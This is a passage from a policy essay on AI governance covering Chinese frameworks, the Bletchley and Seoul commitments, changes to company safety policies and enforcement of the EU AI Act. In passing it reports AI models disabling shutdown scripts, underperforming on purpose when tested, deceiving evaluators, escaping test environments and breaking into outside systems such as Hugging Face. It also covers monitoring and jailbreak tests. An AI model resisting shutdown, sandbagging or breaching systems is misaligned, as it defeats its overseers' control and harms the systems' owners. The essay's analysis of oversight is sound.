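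Evidence from legislation gives Mittelstadt some support. Schwab and colleagues found that the twenty jurisdictions they studied had "converge[d] on form, but diverge[d] on force". Sixteen address at least three of the four areas studied, which include risk assessment and incident reporting. But outside the EU, none legally requires developers of general-purpose models to have them evaluated. Most bodies that evaluate models have no power to act on what they find.

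But principles can influence a law even if no one obeys them as principles. The OECD's recommendation includes a definition of an AI system, which OECD governments revised in November 2023. The revised version describes a machine-based system that, for "explicit or implicit objectives", "infers, from the input ...", such as predictions, content or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual environments. The OECD lists the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations among those that use its definition in legislation, frameworks or guidance.

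The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines an AI system in almost the same phrases as the OECD does, and one of its recitals states that the definition should align closely with the work of international organisations. California's SB 53 also defines an AI model by its ability to infer from input how to generate outputs, for "explicit or implicit objectives". These phrases are unusual enough that coincidence is very unlikely, which makes this one of the easiest links to demonstrate between a published list of principles and a binding law.

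The OECD definition has little to do with catastrophic risk, however. It covers both a small program that sorts CVs and the most capable model in the world, and it includes no threshold for capability or danger. Legislators who wanted to single out dangerous models had to add their own threshold, usually an amount of training compute. The OECD gave them a common term for what they were regulating, but its principles had no visible influence on how they decided which systems could cause a catastrophe.

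### Loss of control in Chinese policy

The concern in the Beijing principles has since appeared in official Chinese documents, especially the AI Safety Governance Framework. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published a version of the framework every September since 2024. According to Xinhuanet's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026), the country's internet regulator guided the committee's work on the latest version.

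The framework is not a law, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. But in CCTV News's *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a measuring stick that regulators can use to assess companies, which gives companies a reason to comply before anyone forces them to. This makes it stronger than the Beijing principles.

Loss of control has become more prominent with each version of China's framework. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the first version treated it as an extreme scenario in which AI became self-aware and escaped human control. It appeared among indirect effects such as unemployment and students' loss of creativity.

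In 2025, the second version of the framework added a governing principle on preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, an AI researcher quoted in China Daily, called the change in thinking a "major leap" and linked the framework to humanity's long-term survival. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also saw growing concern about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

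TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further by listing the relevant behaviour as a fault in current models. To complete a task, a model may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. In this account, such behaviour no longer requires self-awareness, only a goal and a way around the rules. The committee cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse on tests once they recognised them as tests, or broke out of a test environment into real external systems.

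The preface comes close to capability caution. The committee writes that AI has begun to show signs of accelerating itself through recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to predict and control it. The framework also calls for research towards agreed norms on catastrophic risks, and for prompt action on dangers to human survival. But the same passage makes promoting AI innovation the first priority, and the norms do not exist yet.

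TC260 grades risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The EU's high-risk category depends only on where people use a system, though the EU has separate rules for general-purpose models. Because TC260 also considers intelligence, a very capable system could face stricter treatment even in an ordinary use, but much depends on how regulators apply the scale.

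Probably none of this came from the Beijing principles. Xinhuanet presents the framework as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal. The incidents that TC260 describes would also have been reason enough to revise the framework. Related work does involve some of the same people. Zeng Yi, who led the drafting of the principles in 2019, also co-led a report for the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) makes "catastrophic and existential risks" one of its five categories of risk from advanced AI.

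The report treats crime, false information and failures in critical systems as more pressing than catastrophic risk because they are already doing harm, and says that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. Where damage might be widespread and hard to reverse, it still calls for developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the option of shutting the system down. These measures are considerably more specific than the 2019 call for research. The report does not represent any country's position.

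The strongest official language so far appeared in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party. In *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. Qing also argues that conventional evaluation methods can hardly predict the limits of what advanced agents can do, which is very close to Asilomar principle 19.

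Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in a Chinese outlet this authoritative, according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The post adds that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view, and that some Chinese readers take the key term to mean a looser "intelligence burst". One essay is limited evidence of a change in policy, particularly when other evidence points against one. Two months earlier, The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reported that China had rejected American "fearmongering" about extinction and worried more about people using AI to tear society apart. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise found that Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable.

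These positions can be reconciled. A government that believes AI might escape control, but is confident of its own ability to prevent this, would want monitoring and emergency plans but see no need to stop. Qing's essay recommends roughly this approach, with red lines that nobody may cross, early warning systems and permanent human control, while leaving industry room to experiment. It does not propose slowing down, although a commentary in China Daily argued that it would be better to "slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety.

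In the same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation. A statute could turn parts of the framework into duties, but the announcement alone doesn't show whether loss of control would be among them. Qing's proposals for international cooperation are also cautious. Because rivalry between states makes a broad agreement unlikely for now, the essay recommends building trust first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This would delay cooperation on the danger the essay describes in the gravest terms.

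## The AI summits and the companies' safety commitments

In November 2023, three years before the *Qiushi* essay, China joined the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries at the Bletchley Park summit in England in accepting that advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not contain. OpenAI and Anthropic have since loosened their own versions of that promise.

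### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) describes frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can perform a wide variety of tasks and at least match the most advanced models of the day. The term also covers some narrow systems with harmful capabilities, so a specialised program for designing viruses could count. The definition has no compute threshold and shifts as the technology improves. That suits a political statement, but if a law used this definition, a company could not easily tell whether the law applied to its model.

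The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They did not mention human extinction. Part of their reasoning resembles capability caution, since they said the capabilities behind these risks "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". They concluded that governments urgently needed to understand the risks better and work out how to address them.

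The countries that signed the declaration agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ with national circumstances. The declaration did not require any government to test a model, license a developer or report an incident. The countries also said that frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and controlling dangerous capabilities. But only governments had signed, so the declaration did not commit developers to disclosing those plans.

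The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called the declaration a landmark. That is fair in one respect, since the United States and China had both endorsed the same sentence about catastrophic harm.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reports that more companies had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris.

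The company first assesses the risks of its frontier models, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It then sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without further safeguards. It has to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and monitor how close its models are to crossing them. The signatories accepted that it should be possible to check whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a threshold as vague as "unacceptably dangerous" would not be enough.

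Next, the company explains which safeguards will keep the risk below each threshold. It might train the model to refuse certain requests or protect the weights better against theft. Finally, it sets out what it will do if a model's risk still reaches a threshold. It may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve this, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

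The other commitments support this sequence. Companies agreed to keep improving their methods, assign staff and money to the work, and publish how they carry it out, although they may withhold some sensitive commercial information. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved.

The main weakness of the commitments is that each company chooses its own thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Governments may advise on the thresholds "as appropriate", but there is no penalty for breaking the commitments. Companies may also change their approach if they publish their reasons. A company that raised a threshold shortly before its next model reached it, and explained why, could arguably still claim to comply.

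According to the UK government, 27 nations agreed in Seoul to develop proposals for shared thresholds, including for models that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Shared thresholds would have left the companies less freedom, but the nations had not yet set any, so the companies went ahead with their own.

### Duties that follow from tests

The Seoul commitments give developers a conditional rule to follow, which capability caution does not. A company promises that if tests show its model can carry out a cyberattack, for example, it will have certain safeguards in place before developing or deploying the model further. It does not have to predict whether the model will have that ability.

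Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before either summit, and based it on what it calls "if-then" commitments. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, so the governments in Seoul were mostly spreading a practice that the leading companies had already begun.

Tests reduce the need for forecasts but don't remove it, because a model can cross a threshold between rounds of testing. A developer therefore has to guess how fast capabilities will grow and leave a buffer. Anthropic at first specified a sixfold buffer. It dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature for anyone to know how large the buffer should be, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

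The results can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing these tests doesn't prove that a model could help an amateur make a weapon in practice. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

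A rule that requires stricter safeguards only if a model has a dangerous ability needs a default for cases where nobody can tell whether it does. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases. This puts capability caution into practice, because the developer has to show that a model lacks the ability before skipping them.

OpenAI made the opposite mistake in 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Asilomar principle 19 warns against this sort of assumption. OpenAI had a detailed safety framework at the time, but someone still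 had to judge which models were capable enough to need monitoring.

### How OpenAI applied its framework to Astra

A few weeks later, OpenAI applied the highest level of its framework for the first time. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of dangerous capability, including cybersecurity. When OpenAI introduced the framework's two levels, it explained that a model with High capability in an area could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open up new routes.

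A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

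OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests with human experts, it escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level.

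The company then had to protect against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. It trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, added monitors that could stop suspicious activity automatically, and limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first. In tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

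OpenAI also ran tests, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol attempted this in 56 percent of the tests when its usual safeguards were off. Astra never did, though it may have held back because it recognised that it was being tested.

The framework seems to have changed what OpenAI did. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and held back one large training run until 28 August. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent, which is a lot for a company short of chips. However, some of the delay was a response to Hugging Face rather than to the threshold.

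OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI had decided for itself that the model was critically capable and that its safeguards were sufficient. About one jailbreak request in twelve got past the model's own refusals, although an attacker would also have needed to evade the other layers of protection. It is hard to say whether this was good enough, because OpenAI had not committed to a particular failure rate.

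AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had complained about this gap when the framework came out in 2025. It found the new version clearly better organised than the old one and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not said how confident it needed to be in its safeguards.

### Paris, Delhi and the disagreement among experts

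By the time the companies' frameworks were due, governments had begun to emphasise subjects other than safety. Britain had hosted the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley. The AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was largely about investment, access and the public uses of AI, and the United States and Britain both declined to sign its closing statement. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, the Indian hosts gave most prominence to economic development and to spreading the benefits of AI.

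*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. Many low- and middle-income countries treat AI governance as part of a wider effort to use AI for development. A government whose citizens have little access to advanced models may reasonably care more about improving that access than about a catastrophe that a foreign company might cause. Including more countries made the summits more representative, but probably also pushed catastrophic risk down the agenda.

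The Paris organisers called global AI governance "piecemeal" but rejected the idea of a single governance initiative. Kerry and colleagues also prefer a network of overlapping institutions, because it can adapt quickly and survive the failure of any one part. Their argument is persuasive for technical standards and research, but less so for a promise to stop, because a developer under pressure in one country can point to a rival in another that has promised nothing.

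The summits also produced the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an expert panel that the British government convened after Bletchley, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. Kerry and colleagues quote the report's finding that "developers still understand little about how their general-purpose AI models operate", which makes it harder to predict how the models will behave.

In the first full edition of its report, published in January 2025, the panel described its disagreements about loss of control. Some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought the likelihood modest but the harm severe enough to deserve attention. The panel did not try to average these views, and it made no policy recommendations. Politicians could cite the report to support either acting on loss of control or waiting.

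Many governments still can't check what developers tell them. Qiao and colleagues used public information up to August 2026 to assess 24 countries and found that most were better prepared institutionally than for technical evaluation or verification. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

### How the companies loosened their promises

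OpenAI made its main changes in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously refused to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Under the new framework, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle that risk through its rules on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

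In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the decision to the break-in and Astra's capabilities. According to Constantin, the company thought a document mostly dating from 2023 no longer suited the systems it was building.

Anthropic went further in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with a list of measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do and a list of more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

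The company gave several reasons. It said that ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade anyone else that a model was dangerous, and that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. It also said that no single company could put in place some of the safeguards it would eventually need. A report by the research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

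Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. This could well be true, but every developer can say the same about the others. If three companies would all prefer a joint pause, but each would rather continue than pause alone, all three may continue.

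Anthropic accepts that this is a collective problem and would like third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. In the meantime, it has made some promises that depend on what its rivals do. If it has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses that lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

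The phrase "highly capable" has a technical meaning here. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably caused progress to double in speed. Anthropic gives the example of a field where systems normally become nine times more powerful in a year, counting both computing power and better algorithms. At double speed, two years of progress would fit into one:

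9 × 9 = 81

Systems would therefore become 81 times more powerful in that year. In July 2026 the company clarified that steady progress would not meet the second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that a steady trend gives little cause to expect runaway acceleration. That makes sense as a definition of acceleration, but it means AI could be doing most of the research without triggering the strictest promises.

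OpenAI's rivals clause and Anthropic's new policy are hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for competition. The companies could argue in their defence that a model adds little risk if similar ones are already available, since they may define their thresholds by any "relevant risk factors". On that reading, though, the threshold would rise whenever the least careful company released something dangerous.

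Outside opinion was divided. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called the new version the most significant update to the policy so far. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated it as a question of trust, because the company had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change within Anthropic, replied that the specific commitments had been a mistake from the start and that public goals would work better. He may be right about the goals, but a company that drops a commitment once it becomes hard to keep gives outsiders less reason to believe its future commitments.

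Some parts of the new policy are stricter. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and say when it considers a risk high in absolute terms. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and the trust that helps oversee it must both approve. The policy also covers "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, including existential threats, and Anthropic handles the narrower legal definitions in separate documents.

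### Outside judgements and outside access

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, counted twelve companies that had published or updated a safety framework in the previous year. Reviewers have mostly been unimpressed by what companies do to prevent catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 AI Safety Index graded seven developers, and the best overall mark was a C+. None scored above a D for its plans to keep control of human-level or more capable AI. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for stricter rules, but the companies themselves have admitted that their tests are immature and their safeguards uncertain.

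Graders who rely on published documents can judge only what a company chooses to disclose. In October 2026 Anthropic tried to address this, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would get much the same access as Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

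OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will examine the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols provide for a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a way to resolve disputes. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

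This improves on earlier practice. An evaluator inside the company could notice, for instance, that nobody was monitoring a powerful model during a test, which a reader of the published framework could not know. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out important information. The policy does not require the employee-like access that METR received in either case.

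The comparison with bank examiners still overstates METR's power. A bank examiner reports to a regulator that can order the bank to change course, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner. METR can publish a damning report but can't stop a release, and both companies gave it access voluntarily. By the time they did, the EU, California and New York had already begun to turn parts of the safety frameworks into legal duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the European and Californian requirements.

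## The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce the risks they find, which the leading companies had previously only promised to do. Legislators added these rules during the negotiations, and they base risk on what a model can do. The older part of the Act bases it on what people use a system for, and covers software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers.

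Both parts define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is close to "expected impact" in Asilomar principle 21. The adopted text from the Council of the EU (2024) also calls for rules that fit the "intensity and scope" of the risks. But these similarities are weak evidence of borrowing from the Asilomar list, because the idea is older. Fry writes that risk-based regulation became popular in Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers thought over-regulation was holding industry back and wanted to concentrate resources on the worst dangers. EU food law takes the same approach to meat, where a sign of risk in a carcass leads to further examination.

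### The high-risk tier

The Act bans a few uses outright, including social scoring. The next tier, high-risk, covers systems with a listed use, such as hiring or border control, and safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Before selling software that ranks job applicants, a company must identify the risks it poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when employers use it as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. The company must also estimate how likely those harms are, reduce them, and make sure a person can oversee the software. It then carries out a conformity assessment to establish that it has met the requirements. Companies do this themselves for most of the uses listed in the Act, and only biometric systems may need an outside body. Finally, the company registers the software in an EU database and signs a declaration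 of conformity.

After the sale, the company and the employers who use the software monitor it and report serious incidents, while public authorities supervise the market. A substantial change to the software requires a new assessment. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is consulting on a template for these fundamental rights assessments.

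A provider can sometimes avoid the main duties even if its product has a listed use. For example, if the software only converts CVs into a common format, the provider may conclude that it poses no significant risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, simplified registration for such products, but the provider must still register them and document its reasoning.

These procedures work best when the provider knows what its product is for. A company can compare how often its software rejects men and women, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no single intended use to start from.

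### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models. The Future of Life Institute and other groups urged legislators to cover them, and the member states added a provision on them to their joint position in December 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week earlier. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* describes how the sudden popularity of general-purpose AI then started a debate about whether it needed specific laws, or even a binding international treaty. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that included duties for developers of "foundation models", a common name for large general-purpose models.

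In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper proposing that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They worried that binding rules would hold back European companies, and Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had lobbied for lighter treatment. Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties.

The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models would have basic duties, mostly about documentation and copyright, and those whose models posed systemic risks would have heavier duties. A code of practice, which companies could help draft, would supply much of the detail.

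Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, asked whether this departed from the original risk-based approach. It did in one respect, because a developer now has duties before anyone has chosen a use for its model. But the legislators kept the principle that greater risk should bring heavier duties, and changed only how they identified the risk.

The institute got much of what it had asked for, but it is unclear how much its campaign mattered, because by 2023 legislators could try ChatGPT for themselves and many other groups were demanding rules.

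### Which earlier principles the Act draws on

The clearest official citation is to the 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a non-binding document written by an expert group that the Commission appointed.

Recital 27, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, lists the guidelines' seven principles, which include human oversight, technical robustness and transparency. Legislators want them to serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct, which are separate from the code of practice for general-purpose models. The recital shows that the drafters knew the guidelines, but it is not evidence that the guidelines led to the systemic-risk rules.

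The guidelines included a short passage on longer-term concerns. The experts recommended assessing these concerns regularly because the stakes were high and the technology's future was uncertain, a recommendation that resembles capability caution. Two of the experts had links to the Asilomar conference. Jaan Tallinn had sponsored it, and Francesca Rossi had signed its principles. They may have influenced the passage, but the legislators did not mention longer-term concerns when they summarized the guidelines in recital 27.

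The wording of Recital 110 is much stronger evidence of influence, though by different texts. The recital lists risks that "international approaches have so far identified", including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same phrase appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU endorsed five weeks before the compromise. Much of the remaining list closely follows the G7's October 2023 voluntary code for AI developers. Both the recital and the code include the unusual risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models".

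The G7 list in turn resembles one in the promises that American companies made to the White House in July 2023. Voluntary texts therefore influenced how the EU described catastrophic risk in law, but the ones with a visible effect were only a few months old, and neither recital mentions Asilomar.

A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties by itself. Recital 110 warns that a model might not do what people intend, but it does not specify how a developer should test for this. It also covers biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, bias, disinformation and chain reactions that could affect an entire city, but does not mention human extinction.

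### How the law identifies systemic risk

The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This lets the standard rise with the technology, so legislators did not have to predict how capable AI would become. The European Commission says the set of covered models may change as the technology advances and societies adapt. A model could therefore leave the category without becoming safer, if newer models overtake it and people learn to manage the dangers.

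According to activeMind.legal's *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition, or of learning that it will meet it, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. With the notification, the provider can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception. For example, a company whose training run went badly might show that its model performs far below the best ones. If the Commission finds the argument inadequate, the model stays in the category.

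Above the threshold, the developer must argue that its model is not dangerous enough to be classed as a systemic risk. This reflects the spirit of capability caution, though the law applies it only to models above a certain size.

Below the threshold, the Commission has to justify including a model. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the factors the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the compute, and the model's benchmark results, autonomy and reach. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can therefore designate a relatively small model that is unusually capable or widely used. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months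 if there are new reasons.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Commission to models that may qualify as posing systemic risk. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-led this year's World Internet Conference report on frontier AI safety. Researchers who study catastrophic risk therefore have a formal role in applying the law.

### The duties and the code of practice

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four extra duties. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests in which people try to make it behave badly, and assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, sale or use. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

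The law does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. For that, developers can turn to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
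- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. They must examine all four listed risks, even if they consider one of them, such as loss of control, implausible.

To decide how much of each risk is acceptable, a provider first sets tiers, usually based on what a model can do. For biological weapons, the lowest tier might be a model that explains textbook biology, the next a model that saves a trained biologist several weeks of work, and the highest a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the current model can do.

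The provider then decides which tiers would be unacceptable without more safeguards, and adds a safety margin to allow for errors in the tests and improvements after release. For example, it might treat a model close to the highest tier as if it had already reached that tier. The provider should go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it judges all the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take further measures, such as adding safeguards or withholding the model.

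This is much like the promise companies made in Seoul, and each provider still chooses its own tiers. The code is more demanding in other ways, such as generally requiring independent outside evaluators and setting deadlines for a first report on an incident. A provider has two days to report after learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control.

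OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first companies to sign the code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

A company that doesn't sign the Code of Practice still has to comply with the Act by other means. Because Article 55 is law, OpenAI and Anthropic can't loosen it by publishing a new version, as they could with their own safety frameworks.

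### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes the powers it has had since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate a model and demand access to it, order corrective measures, and impose fines. The upper limit of 3 percent of worldwide turnover exceeds the alternative limit of €15 million once turnover passes €500 million:

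3% × €500 million = €15 million

The powers took effect just after the first serious tests of the law. In July, OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, and at the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that both developers had informed the Commission before going public. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog, but he may not have known about a confidential report to the Commission.

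On 24 August the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, had found the office's earlier approach very cooperative.

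The Commission's language became sharper in September. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The steps publicly known by then were all requests for information. In an open letter, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines.

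It is unclear how far the Act applies before a model is released. It generally does not cover research and testing before release, which may exclude the OpenAI case because the model escaped during a test. Yet Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and recital 110 recognises that systemic risks can arise at any stage of a model's life. The reference to development would have little meaning if the Act covered nothing before release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that described the case as a murky area for enforcement.

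The same report put the AI Office's safety unit at only about 40 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small unit can send questionnaires, but it would struggle to evaluate several frontier models at once. The letter also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to check their claims about compute and test results.

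Legislators postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025.

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
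|---|---|---|
| Reason for the rules | What people use the system for | What the model can do, and its reach |
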